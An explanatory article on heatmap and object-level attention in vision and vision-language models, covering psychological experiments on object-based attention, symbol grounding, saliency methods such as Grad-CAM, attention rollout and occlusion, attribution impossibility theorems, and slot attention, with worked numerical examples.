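# Heatmap attention and object-level attention in vision models, and how activation patterns are linked to named concepts

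## Where, which object and what: three questions about a model's attention

Attention in a computer vision model is its unequal use of the parts of an image. Engineers usually display it as a heatmap, which gives every position in the image a score and shows high scores in warm colours. Some models instead divide the image into discrete objects and select among them, which is called object-level attention. Neither a heatmap nor a selected object comes with a name. If someone sees a bright area over the front of a bicycle and concludes that "the model looked at the wheel", the viewer has added the word "wheel". The conclusion depends on a link between that word and a pattern of numbers inside the model.

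A very small example separates the parts of such a conclusion. Take a picture with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and give it a twin in which the colours have changed places, so that the square is blue and the circle red. Then ask a model what colour the square is. The right answer is "red" for the original picture and "blue" for the twin. Three questions arise about the model's answer:

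1. Where in the image does the evidence lie? (In the left half, for both pictures.)
2. Which object did the model select? (The square, if it selected an object at all.)
3. What is that object, or its colour, called?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A heatmap that highlights the left half marks the correct place in both pictures, although the correct words differ. A model could select the square as a unit and still attach the wrong colour word to it. It could also produce "red" for the original picture without having selected any object, because most of the squares in its training images were red.

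The twin also shows why the question about objects must be asked separately. Both pictures contain red, blue, a square and a circle, with one shape on each side. Only the pairing of colour with shape differs. Representing which features belong to the same object is called binding. A model that kept only a tally of features would give the same answer to both pictures and get one of them wrong.

In this example the square is the only object in the left half, so we can't tell from a heatmap whether the model selected the left half or the square. Distinguishing the two requires either two objects in the same place or one object that spans two places. Psychologists designed both kinds of test for human viewers long before vision models had attention.

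### Attention to places and attention to objects

Until the early 1980s, most psychologists described visual attention as a spotlight that moved across the visual field and improved the processing of whatever it fell on. In later versions the spotlight could widen like a zoom lens or fade towards its edges, but it still selected a region of space. A heatmap also represents attention as regions of space.

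In *Selective attention and the organization of visual information* (1984), the psychologist John Duncan reported four experiments with 108 volunteers in which two objects shared one place. Each display showed a box with a line struck through it, appeared briefly at the centre of gaze and measured less than one degree of visual angle. The box was small or large and had a gap on its left or right side. The line was dotted or dashed and leaned to the left or the right. Volunteers could judge two properties of the same object, such as the size of the box and the side of its gap, as accurately as one, but their accuracy fell when the properties belonged to different objects, such as the size of the box and the tilt of the line. If attention worked like a spotlight, aiming it at the box would have covered the line as well, and all four properties should have been equally easy to report. Duncan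 found that neither the similarity or difficulty of the judgements nor the spatial arrangement of the information could explain the result.

In a footnote, Duncan recorded an objection from the psychologist Michael Posner, who suggested that a spotlight might work in three dimensions. If viewers saw the line and the box at different depths, attention could still have selected a region of space. The objection is hard to rule out, but it leaves much of the case for object-level attention in place, because in a flat drawing a viewer must already have sorted the strokes into two things before one can seem to lie in front of the other.

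Ten years later, Egly, Driver and Rafal (1994), in *Shifting visual attention between objects and locations*, tested the case of two places in one object. Viewers saw two outline rectangles side by side. A cue marked one of the four ends, and viewers then had to detect a change in brightness, which occurred at the cued end on 75% of trials. The remaining trials were split equally between the far end of the same rectangle and the neighbouring end of the other rectangle. Those two ends were equally far from the cue, so a spotlight of attention that weakened with distance would have favoured neither. Viewers responded fastest at the cued end, which is an effect of place. They also responded faster at the far end of the cued rectangle than at the neighbouring end of the other one, which looks like an effect of the object.

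Egly and colleagues ran the task with patients who had damage to the parietal lobe, a region towards the top and back of the brain that helps direct attention. In patients with damage on the right, the extra delay in shifting attention to the other rectangle was the same on both sides of the visual field, which indicated a spatial deficit. In patients with damage on the left, the delay was longer on the side opposite the injury, which indicated an object-based deficit.

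The rectangle result has proved fragile. Pilz, Roggeveen and colleagues (2012), in *How Prevalent Is Object-Based Attention?*, tested 60 people in one experiment and another 120 in the next, and found the object effect only when the rectangles lay horizontally. Francis and Thunell (2022), in *Excess success in articles on object-based attention*, then examined 37 articles that each contained at least four experiments. Experiments with small samples should sometimes miss a small effect. Even if four experiments each have an 80% chance of success, all four will succeed only 41% of the time. Based on the articles' own figures, the run of successes in 19 of the 37 had a probability below 10%.

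Francis and Thunell also ran the task themselves, online, with 264 people. Responses averaged 559 milliseconds at the cued end, 599 at the other end of the same rectangle and 613 at the end of the other rectangle, so the object effect was 14 milliseconds. It was 32.6 milliseconds for horizontal rectangles and −4.1 for vertical ones, a slight reversal that did not differ reliably from zero. One possibility they raise is that an advantage for staying within an object overlaps with an advantage for moving attention sideways instead of up or down. The two would work together with horizontal rectangles and oppose each other with vertical ones. If they simply add, the object effect would be about 14 milliseconds and the direction effect about 18.

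So the effect of objects in this task is probably real on average, but it is small and easily confused with something else. Duncan's displays avoid this confusion because the line and the box are in the same place, so attention has no distance to travel. *Neural Mechanisms of Object Prioritization in Vision* (2025) cites findings from patients that parietal damage makes it harder to attend to several objects at once.

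Psychologists disagree about how a viewer comes to have objects to select. In their feature-integration theory of attention, Treisman and Gelade proposed that the visual system registers features early, automatically and in parallel across the visual field, and identifies objects only later, with focused attention. On that account, the two-shape picture and its twin would yield the same colours and shapes at the early stage, and attention would then match each colour to its shape. A viewer whose attention fails may therefore report a blue square when looking at the original picture. Psychologists call such errors illusory conjunctions, and some patients with parietal damage seem especially prone to them. Other psychologists hold that the visual system assembles whole objects before attention acts, and that attention selects among them.

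### What a vision model computes

A vision transformer, a widely used type of image network, first divides an image by position into small squares called patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and updates that list at each layer. The values of the network's internal units for a given image are called activations, and together they form an activation pattern.

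Attention weights determine how information passes between patches. The network compares each patch with all the patches in the image, converts the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the patches in those proportions. If a patch on the red square gives a total weight of 0.6 to patches on the square, 0.3 to the background and 0.1 to the blue circle, six tenths of the mixture comes from the square. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in components called attention heads. Each head has its own weights, so a network with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 sets of weights per image.

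This operation has little in common with the attention that Duncan studied except the name. Psychologists infer human attention from speed and accuracy, whereas anyone with access to the model can read an attention weight directly. The weight is a number that sets a proportion in a mixture. A large weight does not establish that the information mattered to the answer, because later layers may discard it. The procedure also does not require the patches of the square to act as a unit. Some designs add this requirement, such as slot attention, in which a small set of vectors compete to represent the objects in an image.

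A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. In a common design, an image network supplies the patch vectors, a small connecting network converts them into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model predicts the answer one word or piece of a word at a time. The model therefore computes the word "red" from both the patches and the question. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, point out that the visual units take continuous values and do not correspond to discrete, symbol-like tokens. A word is one entry in a finite vocabulary, while a patch vector can take any of an enormous range of values, and a patch on the edge of the square holds some red and some background.

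### Symbols and activation patterns

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced the standard terms for this difference in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). In a symbolic representation, discrete tokens stand for the concepts that people consciously use, and rules combine the tokens. A symbolic description of the two-shape picture might read RED(square), BLUE(circle), and swapping RED and BLUE would describe its twin. In a sub-symbolic representation, many units represent the content together through graded numerical values. Each unit contributes something finer than a concept, need not stand for anything people have a word for, and can help represent many different things.

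Smolensky illustrated the consequences with coffee. Subtracting the activity pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it leaves a remainder that can serve as a representation of coffee. But it represents coffee as found in a cup, a brown liquid with curved sides touching porcelain, and starting from a can of coffee would have left a different remainder. Similarly, in a vision model, the activity that goes with the red of the square may differ from the activity that goes with the red of the circle in the twin, and anyone who labels both "red" has decided that they are similar enough to share the label.

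Symbols avoid that problem but have another, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how a symbol could mean anything to a system that connects it only with other symbols. He compared this to learning a first language from a dictionary written entirely in that language, where every definition leads to more unknown words. A program that stores RED(square) can correctly derive that something is red, but it would do so just as well if the symbol were X17 instead of RED. Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to categories that a system learns from its senses, and building the rest of the vocabulary from those symbols.

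For vision models, grounding is the connection between a word and the part of the image or the world that it refers to. A VLM combines graded activity with words, so both Smolensky's difficulty and Harnad's apply to it. Researchers can attach a word to an activation pattern in several ways, such as comparing the pattern with images that people have labelled, but whether the word fits has to be checked separately.

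### When a label is reliable

The plausibility of an explanation is how convincing it looks to a person, and its faithfulness is how well it matches what actually drove the model's output. The two are easily confused. Suppose a model's training images contained only red squares, and it learned to answer "red" whenever it detects a square's outline. Given a picture of a red square, it answers correctly and the heatmap highlights the square. A viewer will naturally conclude that the model used the square's colour. This explanation is plausible but wrong, because when the same picture has a blue square instead, the heatmap highlights the same place and the model still answers "red". Conversely, if a model did judge the colour from a thin strip along one edge, a heatmap of that strip would be faithful but would strike most people as odd.

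Three conditions would make the link between an activation pattern and a label reliable:

- The pattern appears when the concept is present.
- The pattern stays away when the concept is absent.
- Changing the pattern changes the output in the way that the label implies.

A pattern labelled "red square" should appear for the original picture but not for its twin. The twin is a demanding test because it also contains both red and a square, so a pattern that registered the two features separately would appear for it too. Suppressing the pattern should change the model's answer about the colour of the square in the original picture, but not its answer about the shape on the right.

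People often check that a pattern appears when a concept is present but neglect to check that it is absent otherwise, which matters a lot for rare concepts. Suppose a pattern labelled "wheel" appears in 95% of images with a wheel and 5% of images without one, and 1% of images contain a wheel. Among 10,000 images, the pattern will appear in 95 of the 100 with wheels and 495 of the 9,900 without. Only about 16% of its appearances will then coincide with a wheel, even though both error rates are only 5%.

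Unlike the others, the condition about output can't be tested by observation alone. A pattern can appear exactly when wheels do while the model bases its answer on something else, such as the road. Testing the condition requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or to the network's internals to see how the output responds. Wu and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier research on grounding, which relied on correlations between visual and textual signals, whereas Harnad's definition emphasises causal links from symbols to their meanings.

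Their own test changes the input. They trained small language models from scratch on transcripts of speech with young children, which include notes on what was happening in the scene. Every word received two unrelated codes, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech, so that a model had to learn that the "book" in the scene had anything to do with the spoken word "book". Wu and colleagues then measured the surprisal of the spoken word, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, with a matching and with a mismatching word in the scene:

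gain = surprisal with a mismatching scene − surprisal with a matching scene

If a model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after a scene with a book and 0.05 after a scene with a toy, the gain is the natural logarithm of four, about 1.39. The test covered 100 nouns, each placed in ten sentence frames and compared with the other 99 as mismatches. A matching scene consistently made the spoken word easier to predict, and how often the words occur together could not fully explain the gain. The effect appeared in transformers and in state-space models, a newer design for processing sequences, but not in one-directional LSTMs, an older design that compresses all earlier input into a running summary. Similar trends appeared when patch vectors from photographs replaced the written scene notes.

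A positive gain shows that the word depends on the scene, which is more than a correlation between a heatmap and a caption can show. The gain alone does not identify which activation pattern carried this dependence. A model could also have a positive gain for both "red" and "square" without representing that the square is the red object.

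## How heatmaps are computed and what they leave out

Heatmaps are either saliency maps or attention maps. A saliency map estimates how much each position in an image contributed to a chosen output, such as the score for "red", and can be computed with input gradients, Grad-CAM or patch occlusion. An attention map shows a network's attention weights, and attention rollout combines the weights from many layers into one map. These methods measure different quantities, so two heatmaps of the same image can differ even when both are computed correctly.

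### Input gradients

The gradient of a score is the rate at which the score changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to rank the pixels of an image. They started from a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight, so that the size of the weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any particular image:

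S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S is the score for the chosen class, I is the image as a list of numbers, b is a constant, and w holds the gradient of S with respect to each number in the image. One backward pass through the network computes all of w.

A colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and therefore three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value of the three, so their heatmap doesn't show which colour mattered or whether more of it would raise or lower the score. For example, if the gradients at a pixel on the red square are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.3, and those at the same pixel in the colour-swapped twin are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.8, the heatmap shows 0.8 for both.

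An input gradient measures how sensitive the model's score is to very small changes in each pixel, which can differ a lot from how much the pixel contributes to the score. If the score for the square being red is already near its maximum, a slightly redder pixel may barely change it, and the gradient will be close to zero even though the answer depends on the colour. The highlighted area can also be smaller than the object. Simonyan and colleagues expected the map to capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used a separate colour-based segmentation program to extend it to the rest. Their object outlines therefore came partly from that program.

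### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computed heatmaps from the last convolutional layer, where the channels respond to complex patterns such as object parts but still keep track of position. The method first gives each channel k a weight:

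αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted channels:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Here y is the score for the chosen class, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

Take a grid of two rows and four columns over the two-shape picture. The square covers the four positions on the left, the circle covers the four on the right, and y is the score for "red". With only two channels, the calculation might look like this:

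| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activations | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 4, 0, 0 |
| Channel 1, gradients | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Channel 2, activations | 0, 1, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 5, 5 |
| Channel 2, gradients | 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 |
| Weighted sum | 2, 0.8, −1, −1 | 1, 2, −1, −1 |
| Grad-CAM map | 2, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 0, 0 |

The gradients of channel 1 add up to 4 over eight positions, so its weight is 0.5. Those of channel 2 add up to −1.6, so its weight is −0.2. The second value in the top row is then 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Every position on the circle gets −0.2 × 5 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the finished map is nonzero only on the square.

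Grad-CAM thus multiplies a channel's activity at each position by the score's average sensitivity to that channel. The averaging hides some variation. The gradients of channel 1 ran from 0.2 to 0.8, but the method used 0.5 everywhere. ReLU also removed the circle from the map, although activity there lowered the score for "red". Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted other things too. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 positions in the networks they mainly used.

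### Why one map fits both pictures

Summing over channels creates a more serious problem for binding, because the map can lose the information about which colour is where. Suppose a model judges whether a picture contains two different colours, and its score depends on a red channel and a blue channel, each with a weight of 0.5. In the original picture, the red channel is 2 at all four positions on the left and 0 on the right, and the blue channel is the reverse. The Grad-CAM map is 1 everywhere. In the twin, the two channels' values are swapped, and the map is still 1 everywhere.

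A map with half its mass on each shape therefore fits a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle equally well. The network's two channels contain the information needed to tell the pictures apart, but adding the channels together discards it. Any method that reduces each position to a single score can lose the pairing of color and shape in the same way.

Computing a separate map for each word can recover some of what a single heatmap leaves out. Grad-CAM can produce a map for any output with a gradient, including a word in a caption, so a researcher could compute one map for "red" and another for "blue". If the "red" map covers the left half of the image and the "blue" map covers the right, a person who can see the shapes can work out which shape is which colour. This works only if the person identifies the shapes and the objects are in different places. With displays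 like Duncan's, in which a line runs through a box, the two maps would largely overlap.

### Attention maps and rollout

A vision transformer used for classification usually has an extra CLS token, which collects information from the patches and passes it to the classifier. An attention map for one head shows the weights that this token gives to the patches, arranged on the image grid. In a vision-language model (VLM), the map usually shows the weights that a word token gives to the patches. Both kinds of map are hard to interpret beyond the first layer, because each patch vector already contains information from other patches. If an image contains a circle and a square, a large weight on the circle's position may bring in information from the square.

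Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so every token also keeps a copy of itself. Rollout represents the copy by giving half the weight to the identity matrix I, which maps each token to itself:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over heads. Rollout then multiplies the adjusted matrices of all layers, from last to first.

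An example with two patches and two layers shows the effect. In layer 1, the square patch gives a weight of 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the circle patch, while the circle gives 0.6 to the square and 0.4 to itself. In layer 2, the square gives 0.4 to itself and 0.6 to the circle, so the layer 2 attention map gives the circle more weight. After the adjustment, the layer 1 weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for the square and 0.3 and 0.7 for the circle, and the square's layer 2 weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The share that traces back to the square is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

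Rollout measures the proportion of a token's content that would come from each input patch if the network only mixed patches. Real layers also transform the content, which is why *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention and not of how the network's internal states evolve. The calculation also doesn't depend on the chosen output, so a classifier's rollout map is the same for "red" as for "blue". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates what reaches the CLS token, whichever class has the highest score.

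The original evidence for rollout came from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured the effect on the prediction. Across 2,000 sentences, the size of this effect had a correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment model, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema advised caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions, and warned that it would favour the start of the input in models where a token can attend only to earlier tokens. *AtMan* (2023) applied an adapted version to such a model with image input and found large artefacts, in this case at the last two image patches.

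### Patch occlusion

Occlusion uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If a model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 for a picture containing a red square, and 0.3 when the grey square covers the red one, the score for that position is the drop of 0.6.

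One occlusion test used an image of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the dog's face was covered, the most probable class became "tennis ball". Another test used an image of a car. The most active channel in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel changed the classifier's output most. Someone who looked only at that channel would have concluded that the model relied on the lettering. The occlusion result is much better evidence that the model used the wheel.

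Occlusion measures whether a region is necessary given the rest of the image, so it can miss evidence that occurs twice. If a picture contains two red squares and the question is whether anything in it is red, covering either square leaves the answer unchanged, and both get a score near zero. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes a method that measures sufficiency instead. It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips, shows each strip to a VLM on its own and asks whether the target is there. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion. But the multiplication can create false positives, because objects at the top left and bottom right also produce high scores at the other two corners.

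### Sinks, small shares and averaged heads

Maps made from a transformer's attention weights can also show bright spots on empty background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots to background patches whose vectors had unusually large norms, or lengths. The networks had repurposed these patches for internal computation. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that they make up about 2% of patches in DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer trained without labels.

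Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the input. A sink can have a large weight and still contribute very little, because attention multiplies each token's weight by its value vector, the information the token passes on. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) cites findings that sinks have value vectors close to zero. If a sink has a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.07. A patch with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.6, more than eight times as much. The sink still looks more than twice as bright on the attention map, because the map shows only the weights.

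Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no part of the image and where the network can do this work instead. They reported that registers removed the artefacts entirely and produced smoother maps. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) edits the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm patches, which achieves a similar effect without retraining.

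Registers make heatmaps cleaner, but they don't eliminate attention sinks. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), registers take over most of the attention weight that sinks had previously drawn. Most of the sinks at registers pass on almost nothing, but a smaller group has value vectors of ordinary size and appears to send much the same content to all tokens. A heatmap that shows only the patches leaves out the weight that has moved to the registers.

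VLMs also have attention sinks in the image. *See What You Are Told* (2025) shows attention maps in which the word "banana" gives high weights to patches unrelated to bananas, and other words attend to the same patches. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, removing such a sink from models with full attention moved its weight to a sink among the text tokens, not to the relevant object. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same.

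A word in a VLM divides its attention between text and image, and *AnswerMap* cites evidence that image tokens receive very little of it in deep layers. A typical heatmap does not show this, because the software scales the colours to run from the lowest score to the highest. The map can look the same whether the image patches together receive 2% of a word's attention or 60%.

Averaging over heads removes still more information. If one head gives 0.9 of its weight to the square and 0.1 to the circle, and another does the opposite, the average is 0.5 for each. This is the same uninformative map as in the two-colour example, although neither head divided its attention evenly. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity, but noted that rollout can also follow each head separately. The choice matters especially for VLMs, because only a few of their heads seem to track the region a phrase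 describes.

### The case for filtered attention

Some researchers accept that raw attention maps are noisy but think they contain a usable signal. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, kept the heads of a vision transformer separate while multiplying the layers together, then kept only unusually high values in each head's map:

keep a value if it is at least μ + Kσ

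Here μ is the mean of the head's values, σ is their standard deviation, and K sets how strict the filter is. If nine patches have a value of 0.05 and one has 0.55, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.15. With K = 2 the threshold is 0.4 and only the strongest patch remains. The method then combines the filtered maps, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. In a second version, Ayyar and colleagues first multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight.

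Ayyar and colleagues compared the heatmaps with records of where people looked while identifying the architectural style of Mexican buildings. The average correlation with human gaze was 0.39 for Grad-CAM, 0.41 for ordinary rollout, 0.45 for the filtered maps and 0.49 for the version with gradients. These gains are modest compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.17. Agreement with human gaze is evidence that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful. Ayyar and colleagues consider both important, and their maps also did somewhat better than rollout in tests that removed the highlighted regions.

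Used alone, the filter can keep sinks, because they are also rare, high values. Gradients offer some protection. If a token's value vector is near zero, changing the weight on that token hardly changes the output, so the gradient for that weight is small. *AnswerMap* cites a faithfulness test on vision transformers in which gradient-weighted attention ranked first among gradient-based methods, and this protection may help explain that result. Every method in the comparison was at best moderately faithful.

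In *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, Chen, Tan and Shen (2026) used subtraction to deal with bias. VLMs mark the beginning and end of certain parts of the input with special tokens that have little meaning, so any pattern in these tokens' attention to the image is probably structural. Chen and colleagues averaged the maps of the two markers next to a word, subtracted the average from the word's map and set negative values to zero. On images with labelled object parts, 9.7% of the mass of the resulting maps fell on the named part, compared with 2.5% for rollout over the last three layers. The procedure assumes that the markers and the word share the same bias. An optional step masks the background with a separate program, and any improvement from that step is not evidence about the VLM.

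Another option is to change the attention mechanism. The usual formula, softmax, gives every region at least some weight. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (Martins, Niculae and colleagues, 2021) replaces softmax with a formula that can give regions zero weight and encourages neighbouring positions to share the same weight. The rank correlation between the attention weights and the regions people had marked as relevant rose from 0.33 to 0.37, and accuracy in answering questions about images rose from 70.6% to 70.7%.

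### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) establishes a limit that better filtering can't remove. It applies to methods that score each input feature, such as a pixel or patch, and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's score for that model is the sum of its scores for the other two. Two popular methods meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, and SHAP averages the effect of including a feature over many combinations of the other features.

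The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which in practice means that the output can bend in different ways as the input changes. Neural networks easily meet this condition. For example, suppose the only feature is the brightness of one patch, which is 1, with a baseline of 0. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the patch brightens. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at half brightness, then falls to 1. Beyond a brightness of 1, A's output keeps rising and B's keeps falling.

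Completeness requires a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases, but making the patch slightly brighter would raise the output of A and lower that of B. Suppose someone who sees only the score answers "it would rise" with probability p and "it would fall" otherwise. They are right with probability p if the model is A and 1 − p if it is B, which is no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same can happen with many features, whatever rule a person uses to draw conclusions from the scores. In the worst case, the rule detects a real effect no more often than it raises a false alarm.

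The result shows that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail, not that they fail on every model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the same work, also allows for exceptions. In a linear model, the output responds in the same way everywhere, so the score does reveal the direction. Plain gradients give the right answer for small enough changes, which in this example is +1 for A and −1 for B. The theorems also do not directly cover Grad-CAM, rollout or occlusion, which are not complete in general. Rollout scores, for example, add up to one whatever the output is. The fact that the proof does not apply to these methods is not evidence that they are reliable.

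In the image experiments accompanying the theorems, the methods performed close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about a model, then running it repeatedly on inputs changed to test that. For a question about the colour of the square, one would change the colour and check the answer.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions. Suppose an output is 1 when two patches are both visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding either patch lowers the output by 1, and so does hiding both. Separate scores for the patches cannot add up correctly, because each score would have to be 1 and so would their sum. Scoring the two patches as a group avoids the problem, and *Sum-of-Parts* proves that grouped scores can succeed where individual ones fail. Such a group need not be an object, and could consist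 of half the square and a piece of the background.

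## How models select discrete objects

To attend to the square as a unit, a model needs one representation for the whole square. An object detector can propose a region for it, a small set of vectors called slots can compete for the image patches, or a network can learn to outline whatever a phrase describes. These designs also differ in whether and when the selected object gets a name.

### Regions from a detector

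In the mid-2010s, most models that answered questions about images spread their attention over a uniform grid. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) replaced the grid with regions from Faster R-CNN, an object detector. The detector first predicts many candidate boxes and estimates how likely each is to contain an object of any kind. It drops boxes that overlap heavily with higher-scoring ones, then assigns classes to the rest. Anderson and colleagues kept the regions with a confident class prediction and averaged the features inside each box into one vector vᵢ of 2,048 numbers.

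The question then determines how much each region counts:

aᵢ = w · f(vᵢ, q)

αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σₗ exp(aₗ)

v̂ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here q is a vector for the question, and f and w are learned. If the region around the red square scores 2 and the region around the blue circle scores 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) classifies this model as hard, object-based attention, in contrast to soft attention over a grid. However, only the detector's choice of regions is hard, because the weights computed from the question are graded, as they are over a grid.

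Anderson and colleagues argued that a grid cuts objects at arbitrary places, which makes it harder to bind features of the same object. A region vector can hold "red" and "square" together. They trained the detector to predict attributes such as colour as well as object classes. With regions instead of a grid, CIDEr, a standard score for image captions, rose from 105.4 to 113.5, though some of that gain may come from the detector's extra training on annotated objects. Rectangular regions also separate objects only crudely. In Duncan's displays, a region drawn around the box would also contain the line, and averaging would mix their features.

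The detector can print a label such as "red square" on each region, but the captioning and question-answering models received only each region's vector. The label therefore shows how the detector classified the region, while the answer may depend on other information in that region's vector.

### Slot attention

A detector needs training images in which people have marked the objects. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a method that can learn without such marks. It starts with a chosen number of slots, whose initial values are random draws from one shared distribution with a learned mean and spread. It then repeats four steps, usually three times:

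1. Score every patch for every slot: Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D
2. Divide each patch among the slots: Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)
3. Average the patches for each slot: Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₗ Aₗⱼ and uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ)
4. Update the slot: sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

The vector xᵢ describes patch i, or position i in a convolutional network's output, and sⱼ is slot j. The functions k, q and v are learned linear maps into a space of D dimensions. The sum in step 2 is over slots, and the sum in step 3 is over patches. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small network that combines the old slot with the new average in learned proportions. Another small network can then refine the result.

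All slots share the same learned parameters, so any slot can hold any object. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files, a term from psychology for temporary records of one object's features.

### What competition changes

The denominator in step 2 makes the slots compete for each patch. Ordinary attention applies the softmax over patches, separately for each slot. Suppose there are two slots and four patches, with a square in the first two patches and a circle in the last two. Slot 1 has a score of 2 for each square patch and 0 for each circle patch, and slot 2 has a score of 0 for patch 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, a softmax over slots gives slot 1 a weight of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88 on patch 1, while a softmax over patches gives it 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1 + 1) = 0.44.

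| Scores | Softmax over slots | Softmax over patches |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1: 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.06, 0.06 |
| Slot 2: 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.44, 0.44 |
| Slot 1: 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.06, 0.06 |
| Slot 2: 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.06, 0.06 |

In the upper half of the table, the slots attend most strongly to different patches, and the choice of softmax does not change the averages. Step 3 divides slot 1's shares by their total of 2, changing 0.88 to 0.44 and 0.12 to 0.06.

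In the lower half, both slots score the square higher than the circle. A softmax over slots splits every patch equally between them. A softmax over patches computes each slot's attention independently of the other, so both slots attend to the whole square and give little weight to the circle.

An exact tie leaves both slots with the same average of all four patches, so competition can't separate them. Random starting values prevent such ties, and even a small difference is enough to separate the slots. If slot 2 scores the patches 1, 1, 0, 0 while slot 1 keeps 2, 2, 0, 0, slot 2's weights after step 3 are 0.17, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.33. Slot 2 draws mostly on the circle, although it scored the square higher, because slot 1 took most of the square. A softmax over patches would instead give slot 2 weights of 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13. When Locatello and colleagues tried that alternative, performance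 fell significantly on both of their tasks.

### Why a slot need not be an object

None of the four steps refers to objects. With most of its learned parts removed, the procedure becomes a version of soft k-means, a standard method for grouping data. Locatello and colleagues state that slot attention does not distinguish between clustering by object, colour or region of space, and that it relies on the training task to favour objects.

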